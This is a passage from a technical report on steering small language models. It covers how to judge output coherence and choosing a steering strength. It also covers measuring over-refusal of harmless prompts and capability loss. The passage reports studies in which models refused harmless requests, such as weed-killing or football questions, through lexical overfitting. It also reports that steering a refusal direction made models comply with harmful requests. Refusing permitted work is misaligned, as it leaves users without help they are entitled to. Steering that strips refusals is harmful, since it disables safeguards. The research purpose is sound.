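| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 | Incoherent |
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruct | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | 44 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 | Incoherent |
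| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 40.8 | 958.8 | 24 | Incoherent |

The Gemma-3 rows show the problem with using perplexity as a measure of quality. Lower perplexity normally suggests more fluent text, but here it fell while the text was breaking down. The formula explains why. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the scoring model gives to token *i*:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

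If every token had a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. If a steered model writes "contentment" 100 times, the scoring model might give the first one a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each repeat 90%, because the pattern is obvious by then. The perplexity of this useless reply would be about 1.2.

The ratio doesn't define the three groups. Gemma-2 2B's base version had the lowest ratio, but Jeong classed its text as coherent. Its perplexity of 5.0 is low enough to justify checking the outputs for repetition. The ratio compares strong steering with weak steering rather than with no steering, so it doesn't measure any damage already present at 0.005. The two Qwen versions have exactly the same perplexity at 0.05, which could mean identical output or a copying error.

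Higher perplexity doesn't prove that steering has damaged the text, because steering is supposed to change it. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) steered refusal in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters by rotating their activations instead of adding a vector. They used the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the replies. Perplexity dropped below its normal level when steering made the models comply with harmful requests, because the unsteered model gave those answers a higher probability than it gave refusals. By the same logic, a vector that makes a model refuse more could raise perplexity without harming its fluency.

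Switching languages also affects the score. At strengths of 0.03 and above, Jeong saw Chinese words related to the target emotion in the output of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Steering towards hostility produced the word for "invade", and steering towards desperation produced a word for "searched". Vu and Nguyen found that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes refused English requests in Chinese. Llama-3.2-3B refused in several languages, yet its perplexity stayed fairly close to normal, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the problem. A refusal detector that searches for English phrases would miss such replies too, but a language-identification tool can find them automatically.

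A steered model's loss on ordinary web text rises if the model gets stuck repeating one word, because it then predicts other people's writing badly. The loss doesn't show what the model writes, so the replies still need checking.

### Why internal measurements exaggerate the effect

Measuring how far steering moves the activations along the target direction cannot replace checking the replies. The size of this shift does not show how strongly the text expresses an emotion in one model compared with another. Jeong also measured the shift, and the results ranged from +16 for happiness in Llama-3.2 3B to +7,591 for the same emotion in Gemma-3 1B.

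Part of the gap comes from scaling. The method adds a fixed percentage of the activation norm, so a model with larger activations gets a larger push and a larger reading. The rest comes from how activations cluster. Jeong ran 20 neutral, factual sentences through four models and calculated the average cosine similarity between the sentences' activations in each model, where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction. Llama-3.2 3B scored 0.686 and Gemma-3 1B scored 0.988, so even unrelated sentences produce activations that point in nearly the same direction in Gemma-3.

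The same steering strength is much harsher for Gemma-3 1B than for Llama-3.2 3B, because Gemma-3's activations for unrelated sentences are closer together. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of *s*, the distance between them is √(2 − 2*s*) times that length. For two unrelated sentences, this distance is typically about 15% of the norm in Gemma-3 and 79% in Llama. A strength of 0.02 adds up to 52% of the norm over Gemma-3's 26 layers, more than three times the typical distance. Over Llama's 28 layers it adds up to 56%, which is less than the typical distance.

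Tests on larger models fit this explanation. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found that text from seven models of 2 to 8 billion parameters collapsed when a vector added at one layer reached about 1.4 to 1.8 times the activation norm. Text from Gemma-3-4B, whose activations lie almost along one direction, collapsed at only 0.31 times the norm. The cone can't explain every failure, however, because Llama-3.2 3B's text became incoherent even though the model had the widest spread of the four that Jeong measured.

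The effect of steering a small model should be judged from its replies and compared with the effect of random vectors of the same length. Measuring how narrow a cone the model's activations occupy takes only a few sentences of text and one pass through the model. If the average cosine similarity between activations is close to 1, the sweep over steering strengths should start lower.

### Do smaller models break sooner?

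The setting depends on the strength at which the behaviour changes and the strength at which the text breaks. A small model is more fragile than a large one if its text breaks at a smaller multiple of the strength that changes its behaviour. If it reaches both points at half the strength a large model needs, it only needs a lower setting. In the GPT-2 sweep, the behaviour had already changed at a strength of 0.02 and the text was still coherent at 0.05, so the breaking point was at least 2.5 times the useful strength.

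The best evidence that smaller models are more fragile comes from Vu and Nguyen. Their 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of rotation angles, while models of 7 to 14 billion stayed coherent throughout. Both size groups included Qwen2.5 models, so differences between model families can't easily explain the whole gap. Vu and Nguyen suggest that small models have less room to keep different features apart, but they did not test that explanation. Rotating only some activations largely prevented the incoherence. They tested no models smaller than 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold below one billion.

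However, *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) got better results more often with the smaller of two models. It steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four behaviours, using four methods of computing the vector, and scored each setting on steering success, coherence and variety of wording combined. The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the 32B model in 2, with no clear difference in the other 6. The comparison covers only two sizes from one model family, both far above one billion parameters.

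Model family can matter more than size. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range of the models tested, while Phi-3.5 Mini, about half as large, remained stable at every strength tested. Mistral gave no usable text at a strength of −6, so steering away from a behaviour can also break a model. But this ranking depends on the vector and the units. Of the eight models that Liu tested, Mistral 7B tolerated the strongest steering relative to activation norm.

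Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B give some support to Jeong's conclusion that architecture mattered more than size, because they have 26 to 28 layers and received similar total doses. At the highest strength, those doses were 130% to 140% of the norm. GPT-2 received only 60%, so its coherent text is weak evidence that a 124M model is as robust as the larger ones.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* found that steering had less effect as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It fitted this curve to the peak effect *y*, with *x* as the size in billions:

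$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Extending this curve to small models would be a mistake. It has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three model sizes, so a close fit is little evidence that its shape is right. For a 350M model it gives a *y* of about 2.15, which is impossible if *y* is a change in probability, as the method suggests. The study also measured answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal, which don't show when generated text becomes incoherent.

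Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, did include models below a billion parameters and found no steady trend with size. Billa steered five Pythia models between pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, and measured the change in the target word's probability. Averaged over 23 pairs, the change was 0.011 at 160M, 0.038 at 410M, 0.022 at 1 billion, 0.030 at 2.8 billion and 0.037 at 6.9 billion. The 160M model was the hardest to steer, but the 410M model responded as strongly as the 6.9-billion model. Like the Llama 2 study, this one measured the effect of steering, not the strength at which text breaks.

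Some direct evidence exists on text breakdown in sub-billion models, but it doesn't settle whether their usable range of steering strengths is narrower than that of larger models. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) steered seven Qwen models towards repetition, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct showed one of the clearest increases as strength rose. This shows how readily a 0.5B model can repeat itself when a vector is designed to cause repetition, but not how readily it does so as a side effect of other steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found curves of the same general shape in GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B as in models ten times larger, but a similar shape doesn't mean the usable range is equally wide.

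There appear to be no published sweeps of this kind for Gemma 3 270M or for SmolLM2 at 135M and 360M. Gemma 3 270M calls for particular caution because two larger models in its family have very narrow cones. A good way to test the size hypothesis would be to take one family, such as Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, compute vectors from the same data, steer at the same relative depth, and compare the ratio of breaking strength to useful strength at each size. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to worry that small models break sooner, but that worry is a poor basis for choosing a steering strength.

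### When to stop raising the strength

No one has established a rule for when to stop increasing the steering strength in models under a billion parameters. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have mostly used on larger models, and its cut-offs are starting points to adjust.

1. Begin with a strength of zero, then 0.005 of the activation norm at every layer, which Jeong found to be a safe start in all nine models. Keep doubling it, then test a few values around the point where the behaviour changes. For steering at a single layer of GPT-2, the same total dose would be about 6% of the norm.

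2. Let the replies run to the length that users will see. Deshpande and colleagues used 256 tokens because some failures appear only in longer text, while most earlier studies had stopped before 128.

3. At each strength, record the share of all prompts that get a coherent reply showing the target behaviour. This prevents a string of joyful words from counting as joy.

4. Measure repetition with the distinct-bigram ratio, which is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Ten repeats of "contentment" contain nine two-word sequences but only one distinct one, giving 0.11. Liu treated anything under 0.30 as collapsed. Ordinary text also repeats itself more as it gets longer, so compare replies of equal length, and compare them with the unsteered model's, since small models often repeat themselves anyway.

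5. Check for repetition between replies too. Deshpande and colleagues put replies together and measured how much a compression program could shrink them. Stronger steering usually made the set more compressible, even where individual replies kept a varied vocabulary. If replies to unrelated prompts start to look alike, the vector may be drowning out the prompt.

6. Score the replies with the unsteered model and treat a large change in perplexity in either direction as a reason to investigate. Halving or doubling is a sensible trigger, but neither should reject a setting by itself.

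7. Read at least 20 replies at each promising strength, mixed with unsteered ones and without labels. Look for other languages, ignored questions, and sentences that are fluent but empty.

8. Stop when more than 10% of replies are incoherent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which steered a much larger OpenAI model, used this limit. If the unsteered small model already exceeds it, set a limit on the increase instead.

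Checking the 10% limit requires enough prompts to estimate the rate of incoherent replies precisely. Five incoherent replies out of 50 give a rate of 10%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. With 20 out of 200, the rate is the same and the interval runs from about 7% to 15%.

The OpenAI study chose the highest strength within its limit because it wanted to see each vector's full effect. For a model that people will use, the lowest strength that achieves the intended change is a better choice, given how quickly the cost grows. Where the trade-off is unclear, Deshpande and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

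$$H = \frac{3}{1/s + 1/c + 1/d}$$

The harmonic mean drops sharply when one measure is low, even if the other two are high. A setting that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Each measure was rescaled to the range seen in the sweep, so adding an extreme strength can change the scores of all the other strengths.

If no strength changes the behaviour without breaking the text, the layer may be wrong. Billa found that subtracting a refusal vector at half strength in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct removed refusal at layer 13 but had no effect at layer 0. At four times that strength or more, the replies degenerated into repetition. Increasing the strength at an unresponsive layer can therefore break the text before it changes the behaviour, so it is better to try a few strengths at each of several layers.

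## Testing for refusal of harmless requests

A steered model can write fluent text and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill weeds. Checks on text quality miss this because a refusal is coherent, and a test with only harmful prompts counts refusals as successes. Detecting over-refusal requires harmless prompts that look harmful and a judge that can tell an answer from a polite evasion.

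### How models come to refuse alarming words

Safety training examples usually pair an alarming request with a refusal. If "kill" nearly always comes before "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a model can fit the data by reacting to the word and ignoring the rest of the request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting in *XSTest*. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model where to buy a can of coke, it refused to help anyone obtain illegal drugs.

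Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the link between words and refusals directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions plus 256 harmful requests, each with a response explaining why the request was harmful. They then made five versions of the data. In each version they added a stock refusal sentence to about 51 responses, the ones whose request contained a chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Every resulting model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than the model without stock refusals did, by 6 to 24 points. For "shoot", the rate fell from 88% to 72%. There were only 50 questions per word, so the smaller drops could be chance, but all five went the same way. (Questions about money also suffered in the other four versions, so the effect was not perfectly confined to the chosen word.)

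Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a mathematical account of why refusals spread. Suppose one training step teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt *x*. The probability that it refuses another prompt *x′* then changes roughly in proportion to a similarity *K*:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

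Here *z* stands for the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>*z* measures how much each parameter affects them. Training on *x* changes the parameters that matter for *x*. If the same parameters matter for *x′*, the model learns to refuse *x′* too.

A toy example has three parameters and a single score. The score's gradient is (2, 1, 0) for "kill a person", (2, 0, 1) for "kill a Python process" and (0, 0, 3) for "bake a loaf". The similarity of two prompts is the dot product of their gradients, which is 5 for the first prompt with itself, 4 for the first and second, and 0 for the first and third. Teaching the model to refuse the first prompt therefore affects the Python prompt four-fifths as much as the first prompt and doesn't affect the baking prompt.

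Lu and colleagues measured this similarity between 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes and found that it stayed high throughout training. They also fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. Refusal rates for harmful prompts and lookalikes rose together, and the rate for lookalikes ended above 20%. In the early and middle stages of training, the 1.5B model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form, though that figure comes from a single prompt.

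### Measuring both refusal rates

The standard test measures how often a model refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless prompts that resemble them. Both rates are needed because a model can score perfectly on the harmful prompts by refusing everything, or on the harmless ones by refusing nothing.

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, all written by hand. The harmless prompts come in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. Röttger and colleagues made the harmful prompts by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". They sorted the models' replies into full refusal, partial refusal and full compliance. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of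 the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 16%. Mistral 7B refused almost no harmless prompts but also complied with some of the most dangerous harmful prompts.

Comparisons of a model before and after steering should use the same system prompt. XSTest has too few prompts to reliably detect small differences in refusal rates. At rates near 20%, its 250 safe prompts give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the difference between two models, and each prompt type has only 25 prompts.

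Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated prompt writing to get a larger set. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each one into five prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Three large models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The resulting set has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, plus about 600 harmful ones for comparison. Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the supposedly harmless prompts are harmful, so a model shouldn't necessarily answer all of them.

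Most later work uses a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, all of which several large models refused. One prompt is a request for "questionable techniques to subtly influence people's decisions". A high refusal rate on this subset doesn't mean the model refuses everyday requests equally often.

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Most models that looked safer were more reluctant to answer in general. Increasing the steering strength could have the same effect. If a stronger vector raises refusals of harmful prompts from 40% to 60% and refusals of harmless prompts that resemble them from 10% to 30%, the model has become no better at telling the two apart.

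### Keyword matching against a model as judge

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On samples of OR-Bench, this differed from GPT-4's judgments by only 2.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2 points for Llama-3-70B, but those were finished commercial-grade chat models with standard ways of refusing. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports that keyword matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on each model's style. This is a serious problem for comparing a model before and after steering, because steering may change its style, and a model that has learned to refuse with "It is highly illegal and dangerous" uses none of the usual phrases.

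A model judge can recognise such replies, but the result depends on its instructions. Kim and Kim used four ways to score 550 replies to harmless prompts from XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. All the replies came from one fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Who judged the replies | XSTest prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 74% | 58% |
| Model judge with strict instructions | 71% | 60% |
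| WildGuard, a ready-made classifier | 79% | 68% |
| Model judge with lenient instructions | 81% | 75% |

The lenient judge accepted what Kim and Kim call pseudo-compliance. For example, a model that was asked how to shoot a goal in football apologised that it had no physical abilities and then offered some tips. The strict judge and the reviewers counted such replies as refusals. A judge of a small model's replies also needs the separate label for incoherent ones.

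### FalseReject and its result at half a billion parameters

Direct evidence on over-refusal below one billion parameters is rare. The most useful comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, who built a set of about 16,000 harmless prompts in 44 categories and used most of them as steering data. They generated each prompt in a loop:

1. A language model picks out the people, places, objects and ideas in a harmful prompt from an existing safety dataset.
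2. A second model, the generator, uses these to write a prompt that sounds dangerous but is harmless.
3. A third model, the discriminator, tries to judge whether the prompt is really unsafe, and explains its decision.
4. Four other models, from 1 to 104 billion parameters, try to answer. The prompt survives only if at least one of them refuses.
5. A final model checks that the prompt is harmless and likely to trigger refusals. If it fails, the generator tries again with the discriminator's feedback.

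Human annotators then selected 1,100 prompts for testing, which left about 15,000 for training. A typical test prompt is a request for the best way to secretly monitor a child's social media to protect them from predators.

The training responses follow a template of pointing out that the question has safe and unsafe readings, answering the safe one in detail, advising caution about the other, and ending with a reminder. One example question is which secret ingredients food companies use to make children dependent on chocolate spread. The response explains the roles of cocoa, sugar and fat, calls deliberate manipulation a serious allegation, and suggests reading labels or seeing a dietitian.

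Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models on 12,000 general examples from a collection called Tulu-3, with and without 1,300 FalseReject examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the replies into three classes:

- *Direct refusal*: the model declines, or offers an alternative without addressing the question.
- *Safe partial compliance*: the model engages with the safe part of the request and avoids anything harmful.
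- *Full compliance*: the model does everything the prompt asks.

From these they calculated the Useful Safety Rate (USR). With *R*, *P* and *F* for the number of replies in each class, in that order, and *N* for the number of prompts:

$$\mathrm{USR}_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{R + P}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{USR}_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{P + F}{N}$$

The table shows the rates without and with the FalseReject examples. AdvBench is a set of plainly harmful requests.

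| Model | FalseReject test, harmless | OR-Bench hard subset, harmless | AdvBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.1% → 95.6% | 56.5% → 69.6% | 99.2% → 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.4% → 97.1% | 56.5% → 69.6% | 99.2% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% → 99.2% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.4% → 98.8% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 100% → 100% |

In the 0.5B model, direct refusals of the harmless test prompts fell from about 30% to 4%. With 1,100 prompts, the margin of error on that change is about 3 points. The model's safety rate on harder tests rose from 92.0% to 95.5% on StrongREJECT and from 90.4% to 92.9% on SORRY-Bench, and fell by one point on a smaller set. Scores for knowledge and arithmetic dropped by about 2 points each. Zhang and colleagues tried jailbreak attacks on their fine-tuned models of 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters and found no increase in successful attacks,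 but they don't report results for the 0.5B model.

### How far to trust the improvement

The test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, so the 25-point gain partly reflects how well the model learned this style of question. OR-Bench is a fairer test, and the gains on it were smaller, at 24 points instead of 34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 instead of 41 for Llama-3-8B. Even OR-Bench isn't fully independent, because the generator's raw material came partly from OR-Bench and XSTest.

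The OR-Bench figures for the 0.5B and 1B models are suspicious because they are identical to two decimal places, at 56.48% before and 69.60% after. Two different models could tie once on a test of this size, but two exact ties are very unlikely, and a copying error is the more natural explanation. The 13-point gain for the 0.5B model is not reliable enough to cite until someone confirms it or runs the test again.

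In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5B model on worked reasoning problems, with and without a version of FalseReject that includes reasoning. With FalseReject, the OR-Bench rate rose from 76.8% to 99.9%, and the AdvBench rate rose from 66.9% to 97.7%. These figures differ from the 1B model's, so the copying problem doesn't affect them. The added examples appear to have made the model both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

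The USR counts safe partial compliance as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that met every request with a mixture of help and caution would score 100% on both without telling them apart. The FalseReject template teaches this kind of reply. Someone who asks how to kill the mould in a shower needs only the name of a cleaning product, but would also get a paragraph on the unsafe readings of the question.

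The published rates for the fine-tuned models don't separate partial from full compliance, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is full compliance. Zhang and colleagues report both figures for ready-made models, and the difference can be large. Mistral 7B fully complied with 82% of the test prompts but had a USR of 99%. Reporting full compliance, partial compliance and refusal separately for both sets of prompts would solve this. Partial answers to most harmless questions would be a side effect of steering worth knowing about, even if they are better than refusals.

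The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues also recommend it for writing the training responses, so it may favor replies in the same style. Its judgments matched the majority of nine human annotators on 92.5% of 500 replies, but none of those replies came from the 0.5B model.

### Training on harmful prompts alone, and adding harmless counterexamples

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how much over-refusal a safety improvement can cause. They gave 5,000 harmful prompts, disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions, to Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and collected 64 replies to each prompt. They kept the prompts that drew harmful replies on some attempts but not all, since these were hard enough to learn from and had at least one safe reply. They then fine-tuned each model on its own safe replies to either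 the hardest half of these prompts or a random half.

Both models became much harder to jailbreak, but they also began refusing harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, such as role-play with an innocent purpose. Across two test sets, the refusal rate for these prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. For ordinary harmless prompts, it rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. The new training data included no role-play prompts that the models should have answered.

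The remedy was to alternate the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones in the same style, paired with replies in which the model had answered. This table covers one of the two test sets:

| Fine-tuning data | 8B: jailbreaks that worked | 8B: harmless lookalikes refused | 3B: jailbreaks that worked | 3B: harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
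| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

The control models show that fine-tuning in general caused only a small part of the increase. Mixing in lookalikes removed a quarter to three-fifths of the refusals but raised successful jailbreaks by 2 to 6 points, and neither model returned to its original refusal rate. Training on the hardest prompts gave better protection than training on a random half, but led to more needless refusals. Gupta and colleagues argue that lookalikes reduce refusals better than ordinary harmless prompts do. This is plausible given how refusals spread, but they didn't mix in ordinary prompts to compare.

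Adding a few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data may not be enough to reduce over-refusal. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to training data with 1,000 harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of harmless prompts answered rose by only 2 points on XSTest, where the model had already seen the questions, and fell by 3 points on OR-Bench. In the 7B model, the same addition raised the OR-Bench rate from 34% to 53%. They had more success with the 1.5B model when they first trained it to represent the two kinds of prompt differently and then taught it to refuse. Its OR-Bench rate rose from 72% to 83%, and its safety score also improved. All these rates come from keyword matching, so small differences among them are not reliable.

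One harmless lookalike for every harmful example is a sensible starting ratio when steering a 350M model. The lookalikes used for training must not appear in the test.

### How the wording of refusals matters

Kim and Kim found that the same 256 safety examples can produce very different amounts of over-refusal, depending on how the responses are written. Typical safety data opens with a stock refusal and then gives a reason. They rewrote the responses in several ways, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each version, and used the strict judge for harmless prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

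| Safety responses in the training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
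| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. The second row suggests that this is because the model can easily learn to respond to alarming words with any fixed opening. "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with danger, but it appeared only in safety responses in this training data, so it could signal that a refusal was coming. Varying the wording weakened the effect, and so did putting the refusal at the end.

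Naming the requested act helped further. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" ties the objection to counterfeiting, while "this kind of behaviour is illegal" could apply to any request that mentions money. Responses cut to one sentence of reasoning kept most of the benefit, so length doesn't explain the differences.

The drawback was slightly more compliance with harmful requests, up to 6% on MaliciousInstruct for this model and 8% for Mistral 7B. Replies that only give reasons may also leave users unsure whether the model has declined. Kim and Kim repeated the main comparison on models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and saw the same pattern. They did not test models below 2 billion, but rewriting a few hundred responses takes little work, so this is one of the easier remedies to try on a small model.

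### Whether small models refuse more

Two studies found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how often it refuses harmless prompts, although small models should refuse more than equally safe large ones if they are worse at telling similar requests apart. Zhang and colleagues tested 29 ready-made models and found no consistent trend in either Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, or Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion. Llama-3.2-1B fully complied with 78% of the harmless prompts, compared with 56% for the 405B model. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Cui and colleagues found that refusals rose with size in Llama 2, from 87% at 7 billion parameters to 96% at 70 billion, but fell in Llama 3, from 69% at 8 billion to 38% at 70 billion.

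This is good evidence that size doesn't predict how often a released model refuses. It is weaker evidence against the original expectation, because developers give their models different safety training. A small model may also refuse few harmless prompts because it refuses few prompts of any kind.

Models fine-tuned on the same data make a better comparison. After training on Tulu-3 alone, Qwen2.5-0.5B directly refused 30% of FalseReject's harmless prompts and the 7B version refused 34%. But the 0.5B model was also less safe, scoring 92% on StrongREJECT against the 7B model's 99%, so it may just have been less inclined to refuse in general. Lu and colleagues' 1.5B model was also less safe than their 7B model. It answered far more of OR-Bench but less of OKTest (75% against 87%). Its lower safety and lower OKTest score together suggest that it was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless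 ones.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing models at equal safety, and its results support the expectation. When the 3B model was trained on random harmful prompts and lookalikes, 6.8% of jailbreaks still worked and it refused 52% of the harmless prompts. When the 8B model was trained on the hardest prompts and lookalikes, both rates were slightly lower, at 5.1% and 49%. With the random mixture, the two models' jailbreak rates differed by about one percentage point, but the 3B model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts was 22 percentage points higher. The experiment covers only one pair of models, with one training run per condition, and the 3B model is still six times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

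## Testing for lost knowledge and reasoning

A steered model may answer every harmless question, but less well than before. Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the steering data doesn't cover. Finding this damage requires testing the model before and after steering, first on how well it predicts ordinary text, then on knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

### How training on one behaviour erases others

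Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, produced the effect by training a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. The loss for sorting doesn't measure addition, so training on sorting could change the weights that did the adding without any penalty. When the data for each new task also included examples of the old ones, the model kept all four tasks, which shows that it had room for them.

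A small model can also run out of capacity to store new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give a 350M model between about 90 and 175 MB of knowledge. They fine-tuned two very small models on Spanish while penalising changes to what the models had learned before. The model originally trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by losing English. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a modern 350M model may have little spare capacity.

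A lower score doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on nutrition. The original model acknowledged 99.6% of queries that weren't about food, and the fine-tuned one acknowledged 10.7%. The fine-tuned model could presumably still tell food from other topics, but it had stopped following the instruction to acknowledge these queries. The result is the same for a user, though the lost behavior may be easier to restore than lost knowledge would be.

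### What to measure before and after

The test that takes the least compute is measuring the model's loss on general text outside the steering data. This suits small models because every token contributes to the loss and, unlike a multiple-choice score, the loss has no chance-level floor. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of the correct next word from 30% to 27%, the loss on that word rises by about 0.1, while a multiple-choice score may not change.

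The loss can also rise when nothing useful has gone. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured it on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF made the models worse at predicting the answers but better at giving popular answers a higher probability than unpopular ones. A rise in loss is therefore a reason to look closely at the other tests, and these four are common choices:

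| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | 25% | About 14,000 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage | 25% | About 10,000 |
| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems and write the answer | Near 0% | About 1,300 |
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit | Low, but varies | About 540 |

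The last two are worth keeping even when time is short. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning for safety barely changed Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's MMLU score but cut its IFEval score by about a quarter.

Even this set leaves gaps. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 benchmarks that also cover other languages, long conversations, output formats and how much a model writes. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16%. Running all 28 benchmarks on a 350M model would be excessive, and many are too hard for it. It is better to add one test for each thing the model has to do in its job, such as answering in Hindi or producing a valid data file.

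When a score falls, it helps to read a sample of the new errors, since some may be refusals, or correct answers in a format that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Repeating the test with a few worked examples in the prompt helps to separate these cases from lost ability, because the examples show the model what kind of answer to give. If the score recovers, the model probably still has the ability. The prompt has to be the same before and after steering, since small models are sensitive to it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that a long prompt of example conversations usually lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests, but left large models' scores about the same.

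### The alignment tax in small models

The belief that safety training weakens small models' abilities more than large models' comes largely from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They used RLHF to make seven models more helpful and harmless, and called the resulting loss of ability an "alignment tax".

The models had 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the same sizes as those of Askell and colleagues. These counts leave out the table that turns tokens into vectors. Judging by the published dimensions, one such table would bring the 810M model to about 940M, so four of the seven models fall under this report's limit of one billion.

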